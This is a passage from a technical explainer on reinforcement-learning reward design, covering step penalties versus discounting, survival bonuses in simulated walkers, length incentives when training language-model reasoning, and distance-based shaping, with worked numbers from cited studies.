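Reducing the step penalty c also helps, but the safe value depends on the distance to the goal. If the goal is 20 moves away, jumping into the pit is the best policy when c is above about 0.048. At 100 moves, the limit falls to about 0.006. Below the limit, the penalty still favours the pit, but the goal reward outweighs it, so the gradients conflict without changing the optimal policy.

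A penalty below the limit can still trap an agent early in training. With c = 0.01, an agent that has learned the 20-move route earns about 0.64. One that still wanders for 300 moves before finding the goal earns about −0.90, and it can do better by jumping straight into the pit for −0.01. If it learns to jump before it learns the route, it may stay at that local optimum.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out how large a failure penalty must be for the best policy to avoid failure wherever it can. In one example, a thruster pushes a simplified satellite towards or away from a planet, and the satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded only reaching the target orbit, the best policy avoided failure without any penalty, because the satellite could reach that orbit from every state in which failure was avoidable.

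They then replaced this reward with small penalties for moving fast and for using the thruster. The satellite now lost reward even while staying safe, and the failure penalty had to be at least 136 to prevent crashing from being the better choice in some states. The per-step penalties were never larger than 2. A third reward gave the satellite 1 for being near the right distance from the planet, at any speed. The satellite could collect that reward on the way to a crash, and the required failure penalty was 111.

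### Failures that come late

These penalties were so large partly because Massiani and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.6, and the agent receives a failure penalty only when the failure happens. An agent may make a failure inevitable long before then, for example by driving a car too fast to make the next bend.

The penalty needed to deter a move grows exponentially with the time between the move's reward and the failure it causes. Suppose a move earns 1 now and makes a failure certain 50 moves later. With γ = 0.99, a failure penalty of 1.7 deters it. With γ = 0.9, the penalty has to be about 194, because discounting removes more than 99% of it.

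A longer horizon therefore helps, but only up to a point if staying safe brings negative reward. In another example, a robot on a shelf receives negative reward at every moment until it reaches the far end, and it can end this early by driving off the edge. As the horizon lengthens, the failure penalty needed to keep it on the shelf first falls and then rises, because the robot takes into account more of the negative reward for staying there. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable, if the designer can identify it.

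In their theory, which covers environments without chance, no penalty above the required size spoils the best policy. If bad luck can cause a failure whatever the agent does, they expect the penalty to make the agent worse at its task. They also warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration in practice.

### Risky routes

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that an agent with a discount factor of γ ranks policies as if there were no discount but each move had a probability of 1 − γ of ending the episode. With γ = 0.99 and a single reward at the goal, the agent maximises its chance of reaching the goal before a random shutdown that comes after 100 moves on average. An undiscounted step penalty instead makes the agent minimise its average number of moves, as long as it always reaches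 the goal eventually.

An undiscounted step penalty and a discount rank routes of fixed length in the same order, but they can rank routes differently when a length is random. Suppose one route always takes 20 moves, and another takes either 1 or 40 with equal probability. The random route averages 20.5 moves, so an agent that minimizes the expected number of moves takes the fixed one. With γ = 0.99 and a goal reward of 1, the expected discounted return is 0.826 for the fixed route and 0.838 for the random one, so a discounting agent takes the random route. Adding a discounted penalty of 0.1 per move changes these returns to about −0.99 and −0.87, so the discounting agent still takes the random route.

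A discount can also make the agent accept a lower chance of success. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) trained agents on goals such as reaching a target without ever colliding, where only the probability of success matters. If every episode has the same length and the reward comes at the end, the discount multiplies every return by the same factor and doesn't change how policies rank. If episodes stop at success or failure, earlier success earns a higher return. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, a route that always succeeds after 100 moves has an expected return of 0.37, while a route that succeeds after 10 moves half the time and fails otherwise has an expected return of 0.46.

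According to a bound from Adalat and colleagues, setting γ to at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the discounted return within ξ of the true probability of success in episodes of at most H moves. For an error of at most 0.05 over 100 moves, γ should be at least about 0.9995. Setting γ to 1 removes the error but leaves the agent with no incentive to reach the goal quickly.

### Why a redundant penalty can speed up learning

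An agent can take much longer to learn from one reward than from another with the same best policy. Koenig and Simmons showed this in 1993 for Q-learning in deterministic tasks, with Q-values that start at zero. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the time to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states, but with a penalty of 1 per step, it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) describe and test this result in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*.

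The difference comes from what the agent learns before it first reaches the goal. With only a goal reward, the table stays at zero until then. If the goal is 20 moves along a corridor and one of the two actions always sends the agent back to the start, an agent moving at random needs about two million moves on average to reach the goal. With a step penalty, each move the agent tries gets a negative value, so untried moves look better and the agent works through them systematically.

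Wiewiora's equivalence from the previous section shows that this is the same effect as starting with optimistic values. With γ = 0.95, a goal reward of 1 and a step penalty of 1, an agent whose table starts at zero learns exactly like one with no step penalty, a goal reward of 20 and a table that starts at 20. In the second version, no move can be worth more than the 20 for entering the goal, so every untried move starts at the highest possible value.

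Sowerby and colleagues also looked at the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. In a corridor of 60 cells, again with γ = 0.95, the gap was about 0.0024 with a goal reward of 1, 0.0485 with a step penalty of 1, and 0.0509 with both.

These numbers match the return the agent loses by wasting one move in the first cell, 59 moves from the goal. By the time the agent arrives, the discount has reduced a reward of 1 to 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. Arriving a move later reduces the return by 5% of that, or 0.0024. With the step penalty, the wasted move adds one more penalty at the end of the trip, which reduces the return by 0.0485. With both, the agent loses the sum of the two amounts.

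In their experiment, the agent learned faster with the penalty, with or without the goal reward, than with the goal reward alone. The action gap alone cannot explain this. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 20 would also raise the gap to 0.0485, but if the table starts at zero, this would multiply every entry by 20, and an agent that picks the largest entry would make the same choices as before. The exploration that the penalty causes is a better explanation. A larger gap should matter more when the errors in the estimates do not grow with the reward, as with a neural network that is always off by a few hundredths.

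Their other comparisons show that the exact reward values affect how quickly an agent learns. On a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, they drew about ten million reward functions at random. Only about 5,000 made the intended policy optimal, and Q-learning's speed varied widely among those. They then used an optimisation program to improve a hand-designed reward for this grid, which gave −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The resulting values were −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action was correct 88,364 times with the new reward and 83,666 times with the old one.

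In the corridor, every third cell also served as a subgoal, with a reward of −0.7 instead of −1. The agent learned more slowly with these subgoals than without them. It learned faster only when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal.

A designer who wants the agent to hurry could also lower the discount factor γ, but that affects learning too. Dewanto and Gallagher found that Q-learning converged more slowly with higher discount factors, while lower ones led it to worse policies. A step penalty encourages speed while letting the designer choose γ to balance convergence speed against policy quality, provided that the agent can end the episode only by reaching the goal.

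*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares step penalties and discounts directly. In its small grid world, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a target, and a learned model scores how close each state is to success. The researchers rewarded one group of agents with the score at every step and another with the change in the score. For each group, they tried subtracting a fixed penalty from every reward and, separately, multiplying the reward at step t by a discount raised to the power t.

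When agents received the score itself, many of the penalties prevented them from learning the task, and the discount also needed tuning. One would expect this, because an agent can keep collecting reward by waiting in a high-scoring cell. When agents received the change in score, the size of the penalty mattered much less, and an ordinary discount of 0.99 worked well. Lin and colleagues ran only three agents for each setting, so small differences between settings mean little. The choice between score and change in score seems to have mattered more than the choice between penalty and discount.

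### Shorter answers from language models

Designers face the same choice when they train a language model to reason. Each token, a word or part of a word, counts as a step, and the reward usually comes only at the end, for a correct final answer. Designers commonly set γ to 1, so a correct answer gets the same reward after 500 tokens as after 12,000. Long answers cost more and take longer to produce, so designers have a reason to penalize each token or discount the final reward.

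In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue that a step penalty is worse than discounting because it can create strong local optima, in which the model stops before solving the problem to avoid further penalties. The penalty must be large enough to affect the model's choices, but its total must not outweigh the reward for a correct answer. They doubt that any one penalty size will work for every problem, since problems need answers of different lengths.

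This is the same problem as the pit, because a language model can end its answer at any token. In their main experiments, Fatemi and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format. Suppose the model can either guess wrongly at once or solve the problem for certain after T tokens. Solving it earns 1.5 more than guessing, so it is worthwhile only if the per-token penalty is below 1.5/T.

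One of their models, with 1.5 billion parameters, initially used an average of 4,842 tokens per answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 12,104 on problems from AIME, a harder competition. The penalty limits for answers of those lengths are about 0.0003 and 0.0001. The model solved only 32.5% of the AIME problems, and if each attempt has that chance of success, the second limit falls to about 0.00004. A penalty of 0.0002 would therefore be low enough for a typical MATH-500 problem, but on a typical AIME problem the best policy would be to give up.

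The training method can make this worse. GRPO, a common method for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is wrong and earns 0, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, a group of two wrong answers, one of 2,000 tokens and one of 6,000, would get rewards of −0.02 and −0.06 and scores of +1 and −1. A penalty ten times larger or smaller would produce the same scores, so on problems the model cannot yet solve, it learns to write shorter answers however small the penalty is.

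Fatemi and colleagues observed something similar without a length penalty. They used GRPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, and its answers quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Their version of GRPO also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and without any reward, this penalty was the only training signal left. They think short answers probably incurred less of it, in which case it acted like a penalty on each token.

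A discount avoids this trap if a wrong answer earns 0, because 0 times any discount is still 0. The model gains nothing by failing quickly, and an all-wrong group still produces no update. For some rewards, a discount can still create a misleading local optimum, although Fatemi and colleagues say it introduces none. On a multiple-choice question with four options, an immediate guess earns about 0.25 on average. With γ = 0.9995 per token, a model that reasons for 5,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time averages only 0.07. A model that guesses also loses reward by writing slightly more, unless the first few tokens of reasoning already improve its answer.

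A discount can also lengthen answers if failure has a negative reward. With a reward of −0.5 for a wrong answer and γ = 0.9999, an immediate failure returns −0.5 and a failure after 10,000 tokens returns about −0.18, so a model that is likely to be wrong gets a higher return by ending its answer later.

Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that a discount may reduce accuracy on problems that need long reasoning, because it limits how many tokens back the final reward can influence the model. They therefore recommend using λ instead, a setting in the widely used policy gradient method PPO. PPO gives each token credit for results that were better or worse than a learned value function predicted. This credit shrinks by a factor of λ for every token between the choice and the result, but the return itself does not change.

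If λ = 0.95 and the value function predicts nearly the same value from one token to the next, the credits for any long answer add up to about 20 times the final surprise. PPO averages these credits over all the tokens, so a correct answer of 1,000 tokens gets twice as much credit per token as one of 2,000. Longer wrong answers likewise get less blame per token. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that training on problems the model sometimes solves should shorten its answers, while training on problems it never solves should lengthen them. When they trained the small model with PPO on four problems it always got wrong, its answers grew longer.

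They then gave two models a second round of PPO training on eight problems from the MATH training set, with no length penalty. The smaller model's average answer length over four benchmarks fell by 54%, from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, because a gain of 12.5 percentage points on a set of multiple-choice science questions outweighed losses of one to three points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

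These results show that a model's answers can become much shorter without a length penalty or a discount. They don't compare the two, and the case against length penalties rests on the argument about early stopping. Fatemi and colleagues also found that correct answers were much shorter than wrong ones, averaging 3,518 tokens against 11,519 for the smaller model on MATH-500. This is weak evidence that shortening an answer is safe, because answers to hard problems tend to be both longer and more often wrong.

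Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a discount in *IterResearch*. Their agent is a language model that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many rounds. It earns 1 for a correct final answer, with no length penalty, and a discount of 0.995 per round reduces the reward assigned to earlier rounds. The third round of a successful search therefore receives 0.99 if the search finishes in 5 rounds and 0.918 if it takes 20.

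Training with the discount reduced the average number of rounds by 5.7%, from 19.13 to 18.04. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 49.1% with the discount and 48.3% without it. Accuracy was higher with the discount on three benchmarks, unchanged on one and slightly lower on two that require a lot of web browsing. The experiment shows that a mild discount can save a few steps with little loss of accuracy. It does not show that a discount works better than a penalty per round, because Chen and colleagues did not train a version with such a penalty.

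The discount of 0.995 is mild only because it applies to each round. Training stopped each search after 32 rounds, and by then the discount removes about 14% of the reward. Applied to each token of a 4,842-token answer, it would leave only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reward. Removing only 14% over that many tokens would take a discount factor of about 0.99997.

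## Simulated walkers that stand still to collect a survival bonus

In a standard reinforcement learning test, a simulated robot must run forward as fast as it can. Humanoid, one of the hardest versions, uses a human-shaped figure with 17 motorised joints in the MuJoCo physics simulator. At each step, the agent receives a reward for forward speed, a small penalty for effort and a survival bonus of 5 if it has not fallen. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the torso drops too low. An agent that stands still throughout therefore earns nearly 5,000.

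### The price of a fall

If we ignore the cost of effort and set γ to 0.99, standing forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.99), or 500. If the agent instead tries to walk and falls after 50 steps, it earns 5 + v per step, where v is the speed reward. A reward of 1 on each of 50 steps is worth about 39.5 after discounting, so the attempt is worth about 39.5 × (5 + v). To match standing, v must be about 7.7.

The best Humanoid policies in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) averaged just over 11,500 per episode, the highest score reported at the time. That is about 6.5 per step on top of the survival bonus. An agent that moved that fast from its first step but fell after 50 steps would still have earned less than one that stood still for the whole episode.

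Steady walking is still better than standing. With v = 1, an agent that never falls gets a return of 600, so the bonus has not changed the best policy and standing is only a local optimum. But an agent that has learned to stand has to walk badly and fall before it can walk well, and this lowers its return. With v = 1, its attempts have to last about 178 steps to match the return from standing, or 833 steps if the agent sums its rewards over a 1,000-step episode without a discount.

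The bonus affects the ranking of policies only through falls, because every policy that stays upright collects the same amount. By the algebra in the previous section, losing the later bonuses in a fall is equivalent here to a penalty of 0.99 × 5/(1 − 0.99) = 495 on the last step. A designer may well set a survival bonus of 5 without realizing that it implies a fall penalty they would never choose alongside a speed reward of 1 or 2.

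The bonus can change the best policy if even the best walker sometimes falls. Suppose a robot falls with probability h at each step when it walks and never falls when it stands. Walking is better only if v is greater than 495h. With v = 1, a robot that falls more often than about once in 495 steps earns more reward by standing still, and more practice helps only if it makes the robot fall less often.

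### Random search learns to stand

Mania and colleagues trained their walkers with random search instead of policy gradients. Their method makes a small random change to all the policy's weights and runs an episode, then makes the opposite change to the original weights and runs another. After trying many pairs, it moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward. Each policy is deterministic, meaning it always chooses the same action in the same state.

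With the survival bonus, the search found policies that made the robots stand still for a thousand time steps. Mania and colleagues call these "likely local optima". They argue that the bonus discourages policies that make the robot fall early, which the search has to explore to discover walking. They therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it when they evaluated the finished policies. Without the bonus, standing still earns slightly less than zero because of the effort cost, so even a clumsy lurch forward can earn more.

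Even without the bonus, the search failed on Humanoid until each of the robot's sensor readings was rescaled by its average and spread. In a blog post about the work, Recht credits this rescaling with the breakthrough and does not mention the bonus. Other local optima remained. Across 100 training runs, some Humanoids learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl, and Recht describes even the top scorer as having "a very goofy gait".

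The bonus also made published scores hard to interpret. Researchers often reported how long an algorithm took to reach a reward threshold, and earlier papers had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 for Humanoid. An agent can reach 2,500 by standing still for just over half an episode, and reaching 5,280 takes only about 0.3 more reward per step than standing still for the whole episode. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000.

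They suggest that the designers of these tasks probably included the bonus to help stochastic policies, which choose actions partly at random. Random actions keep the robot moving, so it cannot hold a pose. Suppose the randomness gives a standing robot a 1% chance of falling at each step and a walking robot a 1.2% chance. With a bonus of 5 and γ = 0.99, standing is now worth about 251 instead of 500, while walking with v = 1 is worth about 274. Standing has lost most of its advantage because a standing robot can now fall too.

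### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested the effect of the bonus's size. They trained Walker2D, a two-legged robot in the PyBullet simulator, with TD3, a gradient method that learns a deterministic policy but adds random noise to its actions during training. They ran the training ten times for each of three bonuses, 0, 1 and 5, and left the bonus out when they tested the trained policies.

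The default survival bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus, the robot learned to fall forward, because a basic walking gait was too hard to discover. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance but never stepped forward.

Both failures can occur when steady walking is always the best policy. The table illustrates how, using discounted returns (γ = 0.99) for four invented behaviours.

| Behaviour | Bonus 0 | Bonus 1 | Bonus 5 |
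|---|---|---|---|
| Lunges with v = 4, falls after 20 steps | 73 | 91 | 164 |
| Stands still | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Walks with v = 1, falls after 80 steps | 55 | 110 | 331 |
| Walks with v = 1, never falls | 100 | 200 | 600 |

An agent that cannot yet walk steadily can only lunge, stand still or walk imperfectly. It gets the most reward from lunging when there is no bonus, and from standing still when the bonus is 5. With a bonus of 1, it gets the most reward from walking imperfectly, which is the behaviour it needs to practise.

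The experiment covers one robot and one algorithm, and a bonus of 1 is not a general recommendation. If a designer doubled the speed reward, a bonus of 2 would keep the same balance between speed and survival.

In the default version of Walker2D, the agent sets the turning force at each joint. Reda and colleagues also tried letting it choose target angles, with a simple controller supplying the forces. This made the standing trap worse, because the agent can stand by outputting the same angles at every step. To counter this, they started early training episodes from a wider range of poses, then returned to the usual starting pose once the robot had learned a basic gait. This probably works because a fixed set of angles that balances the robot from one pose will often let it fall from another.

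### A higher score for worse walking

The same bonus can trap one learning method and help another. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2019) compared OpenAI-ES, an evolutionary method, with PPO on five PyBullet robots. Like Mania's random search, OpenAI-ES varies the policy's weights and adds very little noise to the actions, whereas PPO explores by choosing actions at random.

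The standard rewards include a survival bonus of 2 per step for the humanoid and 1 for the other robots. With these rewards, the evolutionary method scored higher than PPO on four of the five robots. But when Pagliuca and colleagues measured how far the robots travelled, those trained with PPO walked much better. Most of the evolved robots had found a pose they could hold without moving, which earned the bonus and kept the penalties for effort low. The evolved humanoid moved on the spot to delay its fall.

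They then designed new rewards for the evolutionary method. Rewarding speed alone was enough for the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker. The four-legged ant needed a survival bonus of 0.01, along with small penalties for effort and for joints at their limits. The humanoid learned to leap towards the target and then fall, so it needed a bonus of 0.75 and several other terms to walk well in most runs.

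PPO did badly with the new rewards on every robot except the humanoid. The hopper and the walker never improved, while the ant and the half-cheetah improved at first and then got worse. The humanoid was the only robot whose new reward kept a sizeable survival bonus, which fits the view that PPO needs one. However, the comparison does not isolate the bonus's effect, because the new rewards also changed the penalties for effort.

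Pagliuca and colleagues extend the explanation given by Mania and colleagues, though they present it as a hypothesis. An agent that acts randomly has to learn not to fall before it can learn to walk, so it benefits from a reward for staying up. A deterministic agent can learn to walk directly, and a large bonus gives it an easier alternative to walking. Reda's results with TD3 suggest that the two groups overlap. TD3 learns a deterministic policy and could be trapped by a large bonus, but it also needed a small one, perhaps because of the noise it adds during training.

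### A survival bonus that nobody wrote

Imitation learning can contain a hidden survival bonus. In the adversarial version, the agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent earns more for moves with a higher D. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the formula for turning D into a reward can matter as much as what the expert did.

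One common formula is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Reward stops when the episode ends, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going, however poorly it imitates. Another is log D, which is never positive and so acts as a penalty on every step. The agent may then end the episode as soon as it can, which a walking robot does by falling over.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first problem with two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The expert never moves backward, so the reward for the backward move is close to zero. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and D = 2/3 for entering the goal, so the rewards for these moves are about 0.30 and 0.48, using base-10 logarithms.

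With γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48, or about 0.77. The route with the loop returns about 1.06, because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. The agent therefore earns more by looping than by copying the expert. With these rewards, the direct route is better only if γ is below about 0.73. This is the same positive circuit that Knox and Stone described, except that the reward comes from a discriminator instead of a human trainer.

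A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the untrained agent from an expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. Agents commonly learn to end the episode early to avoid further penalties, before they have learned to imitate anything.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning a reward for the end of an episode instead of assuming it is zero. They add a state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. If the expert finishes its task, its recordings contain this state, so the agent can earn reward for finishing too. If the expert is a walker that never falls, only the agent's failed episodes contain the state, so the discriminator learns to give it a low reward.

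The hidden bonus also makes experiments harder to interpret. On a walking task, a reward that is always positive encourages the agent to stay upright even if the discriminator has learned nothing useful, so Kostrikov and colleagues warn that good performance on such a task is weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

### Survival rewards in 2026

Designers still use the survival bonus, and some make it very large. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train walking controllers for the humanoid robots Atlas and Unitree G1. Their agents receive 30 for every step before the episode ends, and at most 10 for following speed and turning commands. *HuMBLE* gives two reasons for the bonus: it discourages the agent from ending the episode early, and it keeps the total reward positive. The reward also includes penalties for jerky movement, high joint forces and sliding feet. If these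 outweighed the positive rewards, the agent could gain by falling, like the agent in the previous section that jumped into a pit.

A survival bonus of 30 seems to give the robot a strong incentive to stand still. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, perfect walking earns 40 per step before penalties. Standing still earns about 35, because a motionless robot still gets the bonus and the full 5 for not turning. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues used, a robot that walks perfectly until it falls must stay up for about 210 steps, or just over four seconds, to earn a higher discounted return than one that stands still.

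The agent avoids standing still just to collect the survival bonus because it can already walk when it starts learning to follow arbitrary commands. Zhang and colleagues first train a teacher policy to copy recorded human movements, helped in part by a simulated force that supports the robot. A second policy learns to imitate the teacher, and reinforcement learning then extends it to new commands. Most episodes also begin in the middle of a recorded movement. The agent therefore rarely has to choose between standing safely and taking a clumsy first step.

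Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, trained a simulated rat with the same random search as Mania and colleagues but kept a survival bonus. The bonus is 0.2 per step, while matching the target speed earns up to 0.8. They say the bonus discourages early termination "without shaping behavior".

That is true only among policies that never fall, but the bonus is so small that there is little reason to stand still. A rat that stands for a whole training episode of 100 steps, when it should be moving, earns 20. Moving at half the target speed earns 0.5 per step, so an attempt at walking earns more than standing if it lasts more than 40 steps. On Humanoid, an attempt with v = 1 has to last more than 833 of the 1,000 steps to earn more than standing.

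A robot can also learn to stand still without a survival bonus if moving risks a penalty. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a small two-legged robot walks through a maze and loses 0.5 whenever it touches a wall. It could avoid that penalty by staying where it is, so the designers add 0.02 to its reward for each step on which it moves forward faster than 5 centimetres per second. It takes 25 such steps to offset one collision, and the main incentive to move is a much larger reward for progress through the maze.

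Another option is to make balance part of the task. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Humanoid that learns to reach a target position. When the goal was only to reach the target, the largest networks succeeded every time, but the robot lunged at the target at full speed and collapsed on arrival, because nothing in the goal required it to stay upright afterwards. When the goal also required the robot to remain at the target, it slowed down as it approached and kept its balance.

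Giving survival more weight does not always make an agent survive longer. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a simulated body driven by muscles, with a reward of 1 minus a measure of effort, in which the constant 1 is itself a survival bonus. Training for survival alone made the muscles work harder and gave an estimated survival probability of 0.683, compared with 0.691 for the full reward. In that task, the constant already provided about as much incentive to survive as the agent could use.

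### When to use the bonus

A survival bonus helps when the agent falls too soon to learn anything about walking. Such early falls are most likely at the start of training and with methods that choose actions at random, which explains why PPO often needs the bonus and Mania's random search did better without it. The bonus keeps the agent standing still when it can stand reliably but still falls soon after it starts to walk.

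A designer can estimate where the trap begins. If the bonus is b and the agent earns v per step for speed, an attempt that ends in a fall after T steps is worth more than standing forever when

γᵀ < v/(b + v)

With γ = 0.99 and v = 1, an attempt at walking has to last about 69 time steps to earn more than standing still if the bonus is 1, and about 178 if it is 5. If an agent's early attempts are much shorter, the designer can reduce the bonus, start from a policy that already walks, or begin episodes from poses in which standing still is difficult. Lowering γ to 0.95 would reduce the required length for a bonus of 5 to about 35 time steps, but it would also make the agent give less weight to falls more than a second or two away.

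An agent may need the bonus early in training but be held back by it later. A natural solution would be to lower the bonus once the robot can balance, but Reda and colleagues kept each bonus fixed, so their experiment does not show whether this works. Whatever the bonus, the designer should also measure how far the robot travels, since Pagliuca's evolved robots had the higher scores but barely moved.

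## Robots rewarded for getting closer and robots rewarded for arriving

A simple way to guide a robot to a target is to penalize it at each step by its distance from the target. This works on open ground, but a single wall can leave the robot stuck in a local optimum, because going around the wall would first take it farther from the target.

Suppose the goal is two cells to the robot's right, with a wall in between. The only way round takes 12 moves: five up, two right and five down. After each move, the robot receives a penalty equal to its distance from the goal, counted in cells and ignoring the wall. If it stays put, the penalty is 2 per move. If it takes the detour, the penalties for the first five moves are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the total for all 12 is 46. Once it reaches the goal, it receives no further penalty.

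Over 100 moves, the robot receives a total penalty of 46 if it takes the detour and 200 if it stays put. But the detour's first moves each bring a larger penalty than staying put. A robot that goes five cells up and then turns back receives a penalty of 45 over ten moves, compared with 20 for staying put. A policy that tries the detour slightly more often but rarely finishes it therefore earns less reward, which makes staying beside the wall a local optimum.

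A short episode can change the optimum from taking the detour to staying put. If the episode lasts fewer than 23 moves, staying put incurs a smaller total penalty than the detour. Heavy discounting has the same effect. In an endless episode with γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty is about 44 for the detour and 200 for staying put, but with γ = 0.9 it is about 30 for the detour and 20 for staying put.

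### Paying for the change in distance

If the designer instead uses minus the distance as a potential, with γ = 0.99, the first move up earns 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97, while staying put earns 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02. The first move still looks worse, but the robot recovers the loss by stepping down again, which earns 1.02. After discounting, the two moves together are worth exactly as much as staying put twice. Every policy has a total shaping return of 2, so only the task reward, say 1 for arriving, makes taking the detour better than staying at the wall.

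This removes the lasting reward for staying near the wall, but it doesn't show the robot the way around it. By Wiewiora's equivalence, an agent with a value table learns as if each cell's value had started at minus its distance from the goal, and those values are misleading near the wall. A better potential would be minus the number of moves left, which is −12 at the start and rises by 1 with every move of the detour, but the designer needs a map to compute it.

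In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two kinds of shaping on a simulated humanoid that learns to run at a commanded speed. Their baseline reward combined a term for matching the commanded speed and turning rate with penalties for effort, jerky control and falls. They added scores for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and straight, symmetrical legs. Some agents received these scores at every step, and others received only the change in the scores.

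They trained each version ten times. All versions, including the baseline, reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished with slightly higher performance, but its more noticeable benefit was consistency. The variance between its runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for ordinary shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone. The gain in speed may have been small because the baseline reward was already dense.

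Both kinds of shaping corrected the baseline gait, in which the legs turned inwards and the robot often fell on fast turns. Ordinary shaping also held the body at 0.596 metres, close to the specified 0.6 metres, while the potential-based agents ran at 0.639 metres. The specified height was only a hand-picked guide, so the potential-based result is arguably better.

Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based agents performed much the same throughout. With ordinary shaping, large weights led the agents to raise their shaping score even when that made them run worse. The upright-torso term was especially harmful because a running body naturally leans and sways.

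They departed from the exact safe formula by leaving γ out of the shaping term and using the plain difference in scores as the shaping reward, which made training more stable. The agent still discounted its rewards at 0.99. The extra reward this gives for a high score is only a hundredth of what ordinary shaping would give, so the agents could still tolerate large weights.

### Using a second attempt to find the trap

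Another approach keeps distance as the reward but corrects it where the agent gets stuck. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, run two episodes with the same policy, start and goal, and treat the place where one ends as somewhere the other should avoid. They call the method Sibling Rivalry. An episode that reaches the goal earns 1, and any other earns

min(0, distance from the other episode's end − distance from the goal)

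In the wall example, suppose one attempt ends beside the wall and the other ends one to five cells further up. The second attempt earns −2 wherever it stops in that range, because each cell up adds 1 to both distances. Going up therefore no longer earns less than staying put. The reward is 0 from the top of the wall onwards and 1 at the goal.

The attempt that stopped beside the wall could still earn a high reward, because the other attempt ended far from it. The method therefore leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of the policy update, unless that attempt reached the goal or the two ended near each other. As the agent improves, more attempts reach the goal and the reward approaches the sparse reward.

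Trott and colleagues tested this with a point moving through a maze and a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. An agent trained with the plain distance reward never reached the goal in either maze. With the correction, it reached the goal in all five runs in each maze. In the first maze, a curiosity bonus succeeded in only one run of five, as did a method that relabels each failed episode as if the place it reached had been the goal.

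Rewarding an agent for reducing its distance to a goal can trap it in a local optimum even when there are no walls in the way. In another task, the agent had to switch pixels on and off until a picture matched a target, and the distance was the number of wrong pixels. Early in training, when its choices were nearly random, switching a pixel on usually made the picture worse, so the agent soon stopped switching pixels. The same happened in a Minecraft building task, where the agent learned within about 1,000 episodes never to place a block. The correction solved both problems.

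The method has to run two full episodes from a controlled start before it can update the policy. Its performance also depends on a threshold for how near the two episodes' end points must be for the attempt closer to the goal to count. In the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every point is further from the goal than the trap is, the method worked well only with a carefully chosen threshold.

### Guidance that ends early

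A designer can also reward movement towards the target at first and later remove that reward. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) did this in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* with ANYmal, a four-legged robot that learned in simulation to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away. The task reward is proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance to the target. The robot receives it only in the last second of a six-second episode, so it can use any route and any gait that gets it there in time.

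Such a late reward gives an untrained robot little to learn from. Rudin and colleagues therefore added a reward for moving in the target's direction, and removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum, which is the reward for standing 1 metre from the target. If they had kept the temporary reward, it would have discouraged every detour. Once removed, it cannot affect which policy is best, although a policy already in a local optimum might stay there.

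They compared this design with one that gave the same distance-based reward throughout the episode. The table shows the hardest terrain that each version crossed at least 95% of the time in simulation.

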